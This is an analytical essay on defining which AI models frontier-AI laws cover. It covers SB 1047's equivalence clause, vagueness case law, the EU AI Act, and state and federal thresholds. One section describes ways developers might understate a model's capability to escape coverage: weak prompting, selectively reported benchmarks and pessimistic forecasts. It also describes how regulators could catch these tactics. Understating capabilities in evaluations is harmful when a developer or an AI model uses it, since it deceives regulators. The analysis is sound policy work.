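Companies that rent out chips also had to work out how much compute a covered model required. The April text defined a computing cluster as connected machines that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at peak speed. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to deploy a covered model, and keep records of these steps for seven years.

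With a fixed threshold, the operator could count operations and act when a customer approached 10^26. Under the equivalence clause, the amount that was "sufficient to train a covered model" would have fallen each year as methods improved. If progress divides the compute needed for a given level of performance by g each year, the amount needed t years after 2024 is:

compute needed = 10^26 / g^t

The table uses two of the estimates of g discussed earlier, 3.5 from Mertens and colleagues and 10 from Epoch AI. The times are for the smallest cluster that met the bill's definition, running at 40% of its peak speed.

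| Years after 2024 | If g = 3.5 | If g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP, 29 days | 10^26 FLOP, 29 days |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, 8 days | 10^25 FLOP, 3 days |
| 2 | 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.4 days | 10^24 FLOP, 7 hours |

After two years, a customer might need the whole cluster for more than two days or for only seven hours. The operator would usually know even less than an outside forecaster, because it wouldn't know the customer's data or training methods.

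The practical burden would have been smaller than this range suggests. A cloud company already has its customers' names and payment details, so it could have collected the remaining information from every large customer. Judging what a customer intended to do with the chips would have been harder.

### Would a court have found the clause too vague?

Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, courts can strike down a law that is too vague. A federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, gave two reasons for this in *Record Head Corp. v. Sachen* (1982). A vague law doesn't give people fair notice of what is illegal, and it leaves officials to decide case by case what the legislature should have decided in advance.

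Courts require more precision from criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional rights, as Rice explains in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, a law review article. They require less from civil laws, economic regulation and laws that apply only to people who act with a guilty state of mind. According to the Seventh Circuit, economic rules can be less precise because businesses are more likely to know what is allowed and can ask officials when they don't.

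These principles come from *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which a shop challenged a local rule before anyone had enforced it. The rule required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it, because a business that challenges an economic rule before it is enforced must show that the rule is vague in all its applications.

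SB 1047's clause would probably have passed that test. If a leading laboratory had trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, after two more years of improvements in methods, the model would almost certainly have matched the reference. A student's small model from early 2024 would clearly have fallen short. Most developers would have been far from the threshold, and the few near it could have afforded good lawyers and forecasters. Courts also routinely apply standards that are unclear in borderline cases, such as "reasonable care".

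The best precedent for a challenger is the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914). Kentucky's courts had interpreted the state's antitrust law to let companies combine as long as they charged the "real value" of their goods, meaning the price under fair competition and normal market conditions. The Court held that a state can't make a seller guess what its goods would be worth "under other than existing conditions", though it accepted that a law can require people to estimate a matter of degree, such as whether a restraint of trade is excessive. It rejected the Kentucky law again in *American Seeding Machine Co. v. Kentucky* (1915) for offering no standard "that it is possible to know". Under the equivalence clause, a developer would have had to guess how a model would score under conditions that might never have existed.

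The U.S. Supreme Court raised the same concern more recently in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The law at issue increased sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine an ordinary case of the earlier crime, such as burglary, and decide whether it was risky enough. The Court found the law unconstitutional because judges had no reliable way to estimate the imagined risk and no clear rule for how much risk was enough. An equivalence clause has both problems because the reference score and the meaning of "similar" are uncertain.

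The *Johnson* decision also weakens the defense that most cases are easy. The Court rejected the idea that a vague law is constitutional merely because some conduct clearly falls under it. But it did not question laws with terms such as "substantial risk", which generally apply to what a person actually did.

Johnson's case was about a prison sentence, and the Kentucky law was also criminal. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to deportation. Deportation is a civil matter, but it is far more serious for a person than a fine is for a company. SB 1047 mentioned perjury, but a developer that honestly believed it wasn't covered would have had no certificate to sign.

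Courts are also used to estimating things that never happened. In antitrust cases, they estimate what prices would have been without a cartel, and in patent cases, they imagine the license that two companies would have negotiated. These estimates usually determine how much somebody owes after breaking the law, whereas the equivalence clause would have used one to determine whether a company had any duties.

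An imaginary standard can work when people know real examples. Jurors can apply negligence law's "reasonable driver" standard because they have seen many real drivers. When legislators wrote the equivalence clause, nobody outside a laboratory, and perhaps nobody inside one, had seen a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The release of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in 2025 would have made the comparison easier to defend.

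A challenge to the whole clause would probably have failed. A developer facing a fine over a borderline model would have had a much better case, especially if the attorney general first explained the state's interpretation of "similar" in the lawsuit. The developer could then have argued that it had no fair notice and that the state had chosen the standard to fit the defendant.

European Union law has a comparable principle, legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise enough for people to foresee their effects, particularly when breaking them leads to a penalty. The EU's Court of Justice expects businesses to take professional advice, and allows general terms whose meaning becomes clearer through interpretation. An equivalence clause could probably satisfy this principle if officials explained in advance how they would make the comparison. A fine based on a method they chose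 afterward would be much harder to justify.

### What an agency could have settled

The April 16 text partly addressed this problem by requiring a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance by July 1, 2026 on the "technical thresholds and benchmarks" relevant to coverage. Wiener presented this change at an April 23 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). But Ben Golombek, representing the California Chamber of Commerce, said the bill's main terms still created "incredible uncertainty".

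If the governor had signed the bill in 2024, it would ordinarily have taken effect on January 1, 2025, leaving developers without guidance for up to 18 months. The office would then have had to review its guidance at least every two years. In two years, the compute needed to match the reference model could fall by a factor of 12 or 100, depending on which of the two rates in the earlier table is used.

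The bill also required the office to consider the compute used to train models with and without hazardous capabilities, and similar thresholds in federal law. Neither shows how well a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP would perform.

A published reference score would have helped most. Suppose the office had set the reference score at 131.8 on a named edition of a capability index and specified the test conditions. In the earlier example, the uncertainty in the gap would have fallen from ±10.5 points to ±6 before training and from ±9.1 to ±3 afterward. With a 5-point margin, the developer could have been 92% sure after training that its model was covered. The date anchor makes such a score practical, because the performance of a 2024 reference model doesn't change. Apart from conversions to newer tests, the office would have needed to set the score only once, whereas it would have had to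 update a compute figure regularly.

A safe harbor is a rule that protects anyone who meets a stated condition. The simplest version would have excluded any model trained with less than, say, 10^25 FLOP. Developers and cluster operators could have applied it easily, but it would have exempted DeepSeek-V3, the kind of efficient model the clause was meant to cover. Another version would have protected a developer that used an approved forecasting method, kept its records and began complying as soon as its model turned out stronger than expected. That would have extended the bill's good-faith relief to mistakes about coverage while keeping efficient models within the clause.

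In close cases, the office could have given developers advance rulings on their plans before training began, as the US tax authority does when a taxpayer asks how the law applies to a planned transaction. The April text created no such procedure, which would have required staff who could judge a laboratory's confidential forecasts quickly enough not to delay training. Advance rulings would also have strengthened the clause against a vagueness challenge, since courts tolerate less precise economic rules partly because businesses can ask what they mean.

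However, an agency can't rewrite a law while explaining it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates this limit with a federal law on "small electric motors". In 2010, the Department of Energy defined the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's definition because it was reasonable. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the requirement that federal courts defer to agencies in this way (*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*), so a court today might decide for itself which definition of "small" was better.

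The paper then considers a federal law modeled on SB 1047's equivalence clause. If the law didn't explicitly let an agency decide how much compute qualified each year, developers could challenge any figure the agency tried to enforce. Even with that power, the agency might not be able to switch to a different measure after a technical breakthrough. Congress could grant broader authority, but a very broad grant would let unelected officials decide which models to regulate and could raise constitutional objections.

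*Loper Bright* is about federal agencies, so it wouldn't have controlled how California courts read a California law. Those courts also decide for themselves what a statute means, though they give weight to an agency's view. SB 1047 explicitly authorized guidance on coverage, which would have helped the state, but authority to issue guidance is weaker than authority to define a term. If the office had published a reference score, a developer could have accepted the office's measurements and still argued that the law meant the weakest model above 10^26 FLOP, or the strongest. Legislators could have prevented this argument by making the published score part of the definition.

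### How developers might have responded

SB 1047 never became law, so nobody knows how developers would have behaved near the boundary of its coverage. The Institute for Law & AI's paper predicts that an unclear definition will lead some companies to do more than the law requires, out of caution, and others to do too little by mistake. The prediction is reasonable, but the paper offers no evidence from AI developers.

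A rough calculation shows why either could happen. A developer that cared only about the fine would comply if:

cost of compliance < chance of coverage × chance of enforcement × fine

With a 66% chance of coverage, a 50% chance of enforcement and a $4 million fine, the right side is about $1.3 million. A developer whose duties cost less than that would comply even though it might not be covered, and one whose duties cost more would risk the fine. The possibility of damages, a shutdown order or bad publicity would lead more developers to comply.

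Companies in other industries have adjusted their behavior to avoid regulation. Many French labor rules begin at 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many firms just below that size. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software in diesel cars to detect official tests and reduce emissions during them. These cases make similar behavior by AI developers plausible, but they don't show how common it would be.

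An equivalence clause would have been harder to avoid than a compute threshold in one respect. A developer can stay below a fixed threshold by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but it couldn't reliably stop just short of equivalence because nobody can determine precisely where equivalence begins.

The equivalence clause would have created a different temptation, to make a model look weaker. A developer could have tested it with a poor prompt, without tools or with little time to reason. But developers usually want high scores because they attract customers, and an investigator could have compared the scores in a developer's compliance file with those in its advertising. An overly pessimistic forecast made before training would have been harder to catch, because there would have been no public scores to compare it with.

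Choosing benchmarks selectively would have been easier to defend, because the law didn't list any. Suppose a developer's model and the reference model are equally good overall, but their scores on any one test typically differ by 4 points in either direction. If the developer runs five independent tests and reports only the one where its model does worst against the reference model, its model will appear 4.7 points behind on average, even if the reported scores are accurate. With ten tests, it will appear 6.2 points behind.

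Regulators could prevent much of this by requiring a developer to choose its tests before training, report all the results and use the highest score it publishes anywhere. They would still have to check the estimate of the reference score, because a developer can choose which models, curves and dates to base it on without running any tests.

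## How do other rules avoid or replace the hypothetical model?

A comparison is much easier to check when the reference model exists, and a rule that needs no comparison is easier still. Lawmakers and companies have tried several substitutes for the hypothetical reference model:

| What replaces the hypothetical model | Where | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced existing models | EU AI Act, "high impact capabilities" | In force |
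| An existing model considered safe | EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary |
| The best open-weight model | US AI Diffusion rule | Rescinded |
| A regulator's decision | EU AI Act, designation | In force |
| The larger model it learned from | New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | Repealed in March 2026 |
| Compute, with duties that depend on revenue | California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | In force in California; from January 2027 in New York |
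| Compute, with duties that depend on revenue and spending | Federal FRONTIER Act, July text | Revised since; not law |
| A company's own older training method | Anthropic's earlier safety policy | Dropped |

### Models that already exist

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The word "recorded" suggests a comparison with measured results, so nobody has to estimate how an unbuilt model would score.

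Heim and Koessler think the definition refers to whichever models lead at the time. They argue that if legislators had meant the leaders on a particular date, they would have named the date for legal certainty. On this reading, the standard rises with each new leading model, whereas SB 1047's reference model would have remained one from 2024. At the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the best reasoning models, a model that matched the leaders in late 2024 would trail them by about 28 points two years later. A new model with those late-2024 abilities would no longer meet the definition, even if those abilities were what originally worried legislators.

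The Act also doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced. In August 2025, four leading models ranged from 144.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 150.0 (GPT-5) on the Epoch index. A new model with a score of 145 would have matched Gemini 2.5 Pro and trailed GPT-5 by 5 points. SB 1047 left open the same choice between a minimum, an average and a maximum. But the candidates here are only about 5 points apart, while the weak and strong ends of the range in the Llama calculation were 26 points apart.

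The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, makes a narrower comparison, which affects testing requirements rather than which models the law covers. The Code is voluntary, and companies sign it to help show that they are meeting the AI Act's duties. A company that signs can skip independent outside testing for a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The company has to know the reference model's design and safeguards in detail, so the reference will usually be one of its own earlier models.

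To pass, the new model must not outscore the reference model on any relevant benchmark by more than a negligible margin of error. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in its design, abilities or safeguards that would make it riskier. SB 1047's limited duty exemption had a similar rule about scores, but without the margin of error.

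The margin matters a lot when a company runs several tests, for example when it compares the new model with an equally capable reference on five independent tests. The margin is measured in standard errors. One standard error is the typical size of the random error in the difference between two scores.

| Margin | Chance that an equally capable model passes | Chance that a slightly stronger model passes |
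|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.01% |
| 1 standard error | 42% | 3% |
| 2 standard errors | 89% | 42% |

The slightly stronger model's true scores are one standard error higher on every test. Without a margin, almost no model could pass unless it was clearly weaker than the reference, but a generous margin would let many stronger models pass. The word "negligible" suggests a small margin, which makes sense for a rule that reduces safety testing. A company that wants to use the test can shrink the standard error by running more questions.

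The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 used existing models to limit a US export control. The rule restricted exports of the parameters of closed models, which developers keep private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. It exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting a model's export when anyone can download the parameters of a better one.

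Regulators could have downloaded that reference model and tested it under any conditions, but they could not have controlled when it changed. DeepSeek released R1 a week after the administration announced the rule. If DeepSeek-V3 had been the best open-weight model until then, the bar would have risen by 6.6 points on the Epoch index that week. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened an American export control by publishing a strong model. The best open-weight model could also differ by benchmark.

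The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to apply.

### Letting a regulator decide

The AI Act also contains something close to an equivalence clause. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if the European Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Unlike SB 1047, the Act has the Commission make this comparison, so developers don't have to guess the result, though they may disagree with it.

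The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results and other evidence of what the model can do;
- the number of users, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

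These criteria could cover an efficient model that no compute threshold would cover. They could also cover a popular model of ordinary ability, because the number of users doesn't measure how well a model performs. The Act doesn't weight the criteria, so a developer can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. Any duties that depend on designation apply only after the Commission designates the model.

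For most developers, the presumption at 10^25 FLOP matters more. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses that threshold, or after it learns that the model will. In the notification, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission's guidelines allow it to support this argument with actual or forecast benchmark results.

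The AI Act therefore also relies on forecasts of test scores, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer's evidence is too noisy to show that its model is well behind the leading models, the model stays covered. SB 1047 didn't specify the outcome when the evidence was unclear. A developer whose model the Commission has designated under the AI Act can ask for a reassessment after six months.

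Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was almost four times the EU threshold, so Meta would not have needed a scaling fit to see that the model was above it. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply, but the Commission could still designate it.

Article 52 requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, and the presumption is only one way to establish that. Read literally, the article would require a developer below the threshold that matched the leading models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP to notify the Commission without waiting for a designation. The developer would have to compare its own model with the leading ones, much as SB 1047 required, although it could use measured scores for both once training had finished.

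### The model it learned from

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, took a different approach to efficient models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them. A summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, describes the distilled models as smaller ones "with similar capabilities", trained using a larger model or its output at a compute cost above $5 million.

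The reference here is the larger "parent" model, which exists, so somebody can measure its scores. The developer knows whether it trained on another model's output, at least if it did so on purpose. It could answer most of the question before training by looking at its plans.

The meaning of "similar" was still unclear. The smallest of the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 came fairly close to R1 on MATH but fell far behind it on AIME. A court would have had to decide whether such a model was similar enough, or whether the phrase only described the aim of distillation. In that case, any deliberate distillation would have counted, however weak the resulting model.

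R1 itself took far less than 10^26 FLOP, so the law wouldn't have covered any of these models. The main limit of a test based on origin is that it covers a copy only if the parent model passed the threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so copying one of them would not have triggered the provision either. The provision would also not have covered a developer that reached the same performance through better data or design rather than copying.

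The $5 million minimum excluded small distilled models. At the prices in Clark's estimate, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, listed at 10^21.4 FLOP, would have cost less than $3,000.

Hochul had signed the Act on the condition that legislators would amend it. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the original text with definitions that don't mention distillation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms that both the distillation provision and the $100 million test are gone. Hochul signed the bill on March 27, 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

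### Counting compute and money

New York copied its new definition almost word for word from California's SB 53, which Wiener wrote after SB 1047 was vetoed. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The definition has no equivalence clause, date anchor or benchmarks.

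SB 53 also fixes a smaller problem with SB 1047, whose definition applied only to a model that "was trained" with enough compute. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started training a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much compute for it. A company can therefore tell from its training plan whether it is covered.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The definition doesn't mention compute used to generate training text. Whether that compute counts would determine whether the developer in the earlier example crosses the threshold, since its total was 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP without it and 11.5 × 10^25 with it.

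Whether a distilled model is a frontier model may depend on how the developer made it. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If it makes a smaller version by removing some of the model's parameters and training the rest a little further, it has arguably modified "a preceding foundation model", so the compute for the original run counts toward the threshold. If it instead trains a new, small model on text that the large one wrote, that compute probably doesn't count. The two small models could perform equally well, but only the first would be a frontier model.

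Under SB 53, a frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. Large frontier developers, defined as those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments.

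The penalties are also smaller than SB 1047's. Cooley reports a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 1047's fine grew with the cost of training, so a developer that misjudged its model under that bill risked a much larger fine than one that miscounts its compute under these laws.

Because the two state laws use a simple compute threshold, neither covers an efficient model below it, however capable the model is. They exclude DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B, and the leading Claude models that took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, assuming that figure includes all the training the law counts. A company that has trained a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but its risk framework has to cover only its frontier models.

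Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California is still working out how to apply its own law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state faces.

In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute test as the states, and its definitions contain no equivalence clause. It sorts frontier developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

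- A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Very large ones would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

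Spending has an advantage over the cost of a single model, which SB 1047 used after June 2024. It covers training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation across the whole company, so a developer can't stay in a lower tier by spreading its work over many smaller models. But the tiers apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold, and they require both revenue and spending. Three invented companies show what follows:

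| Company | Largest model | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | FRONTIER Act tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $8 billion | $12 billion | Very large |
| B | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $10 million | $5 billion | Lowest |
| C | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | $8 billion | $12 billion | Not covered |

Company B, a well-funded laboratory with almost nothing to sell, has the lightest duties, although it spends five times the minimum for a large developer. Company C could have the best model of the three and still have no duties. Company B would also have had no duties under the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue.

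Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, has since put forward a revised FRONTIER Act. The two other major federal proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up testing for advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

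The SAFE AI Act would let a federal testing center require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into their models. To apply a limit on capability growth, the center would need to compare a developer's new model with an earlier one. Both models could be real, but the center would still have to choose benchmarks and decide how much improvement was too much. If the limit applied before training, the developer would again have to forecast the new model's score.

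### Who can move the line

Unlike an equivalence clause, a compute threshold doesn't adjust automatically as training methods improve, so its scope in later years depends on who can change the number.

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators to "reflect the state of the art". The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware may reflect a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^25 FLOP, but they don't make a model trained with that much compute more capable. Better algorithms do, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. The definition is an argument for raising it, because it is tied to the most advanced models, which have used more compute over time. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in July 2026.

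The July FRONTIER Act has a similar conflict that is harder to resolve. A Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years, considering "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", and would have to set it so that the law covered the models that present catastrophic risk. But the official could only raise it. If a given level of performance needs 3.5 times less compute each year, a developer could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP models with about 8 × 10^24 FLOP by a first review in two years. The official could conclude that such models were dangerous but could not lower the threshold to include them. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the power to raise the thresholds as a way to keep the law focused on developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

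According to that summary, the July bill would have stopped states from adding their own frontier safety requirements, and it targeted laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could not then have filled the gap with their own equivalence clauses. Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

Other legislators have kept the decision for themselves. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 federal bill that also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act will recommend changes to the law in annual reports starting in 2028.

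SB 53 has the most thoughtful process for updating its definitions. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. The department has to consider whether developers could tell before training that they would be covered, how complicated that judgment would be, and whether outsiders could check it. SB 1047's equivalence clause would have done badly on all three criteria. If the department takes its instructions seriously, any new performance test in California will have to do better, although the Legislature makes the final decision.

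A threshold could also change automatically. Heim and Koessler describe one set at the training compute of whichever model has used the most so far, or at a tenth of that amount. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the lower threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This replaces the hypothetical model with a real one and needs no benchmarks. But one very large run would raise the threshold for everybody, and the rule would depend on a figure that companies often keep secret. As the largest runs grew, efficient models would also be more likely to fall below the threshold.

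### A company's own baseline

Effective compute is the amount of compute an older method would need to match a given model, so calculating it still involves a hypothetical model. It works better inside a company than in a law because the company knows exactly which older method it means.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute grew fourfold during training. OpenAI's framework that December used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. These triggers only determined when a company should run its next tests. An error could delay a test or cause an unnecessary one, but it couldn't put the company in breach of the law.

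A laboratory can calculate the increase from its own scaling fits:

1. Train a series of small models with a fixed baseline method and measure each one's loss on the same unseen text.
2. Fit the curve loss = E + K/C^γ, where C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and K and γ are constants.
3. Measure the new model's loss on that text and find the value of C at which the curve gives the same loss. That is the new model's effective compute.
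4. Divide it by the effective compute of the last model that went through the tests.

Dividing one model's effective compute by the other's removes K:

increase = ((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^(1/γ)

Take the invented curve from the section on forecasting, with E = 1.7 and γ = 0.15. The last tested model used 10^25 FLOP and has a loss of 1.847. The new one used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and better methods, and its loss is 1.815:

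((1.847 − 1.7) / (1.815 − 1.7))^(1/0.15) = (0.147 / 0.115)^6.67 ≈ 5.1

Actual compute rose by only half, but effective compute rose about fivefold, so the model needs new tests under a rule that requires them after a fourfold increase in effective compute. It would have reached a fourfold increase at a loss of about 1.819, just 1.5% below the old model's.

An outsider would need the two losses, measured on the same text, and the results of the small training runs. If a company published the losses but not the curve, an outsider who put E at 1.68 would calculate an increase of 4.1, and one who put it at 1.72 would get 6.9. With the right E but γ = 0.18, the answer would be 3.9, and the trigger wouldn't apply. Small runs on public data wouldn't reliably give the outsider the right values, because the company's baseline used its own data and methods. Publishing the curve would help, but Heim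 and Koessler warn that effective compute figures can reveal a company's progress on algorithms to its competitors.

For the same reasons, fourfold increases at different companies aren't comparable. A law could solve this by naming a public baseline recipe and a test set. Heim and Koessler suggest something like a fixed basket of benchmarks, which they compare to the basket of goods used in economic statistics. They consider effective compute a better guide to risk than training compute, but harder to measure and easier to manipulate.

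The result also depends on whether effective compute is calculated from loss or from benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pre-training loss, so a calculation based on that loss would show almost no increase in effective compute from one to the next. On the Epoch index, o3's lead over GPT-4o is equivalent to about 30 times the compute. Anthropic's original policy partly allowed for such gains by also requiring tests every three months. Its October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger, measured in areas relevant to risk, and added a second trigger for six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

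The 2024 policy also used effective compute to define a dangerous pace of AI research. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's best model had grown by a factor of about 35 each year from 2018 to 2024. AI would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of such growth into one, an increase of roughly 1,000 times. Anthropic could calculate this for its own models, but if a competitor had the best model, Anthropic would have had to estimate that model's effective compute from outside the company.

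The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to every frontier model it plans to release, and Anthropic now relies on periodic risk reports. A company that tests every major model doesn't need to estimate how much compute an older method would have used to train each one.
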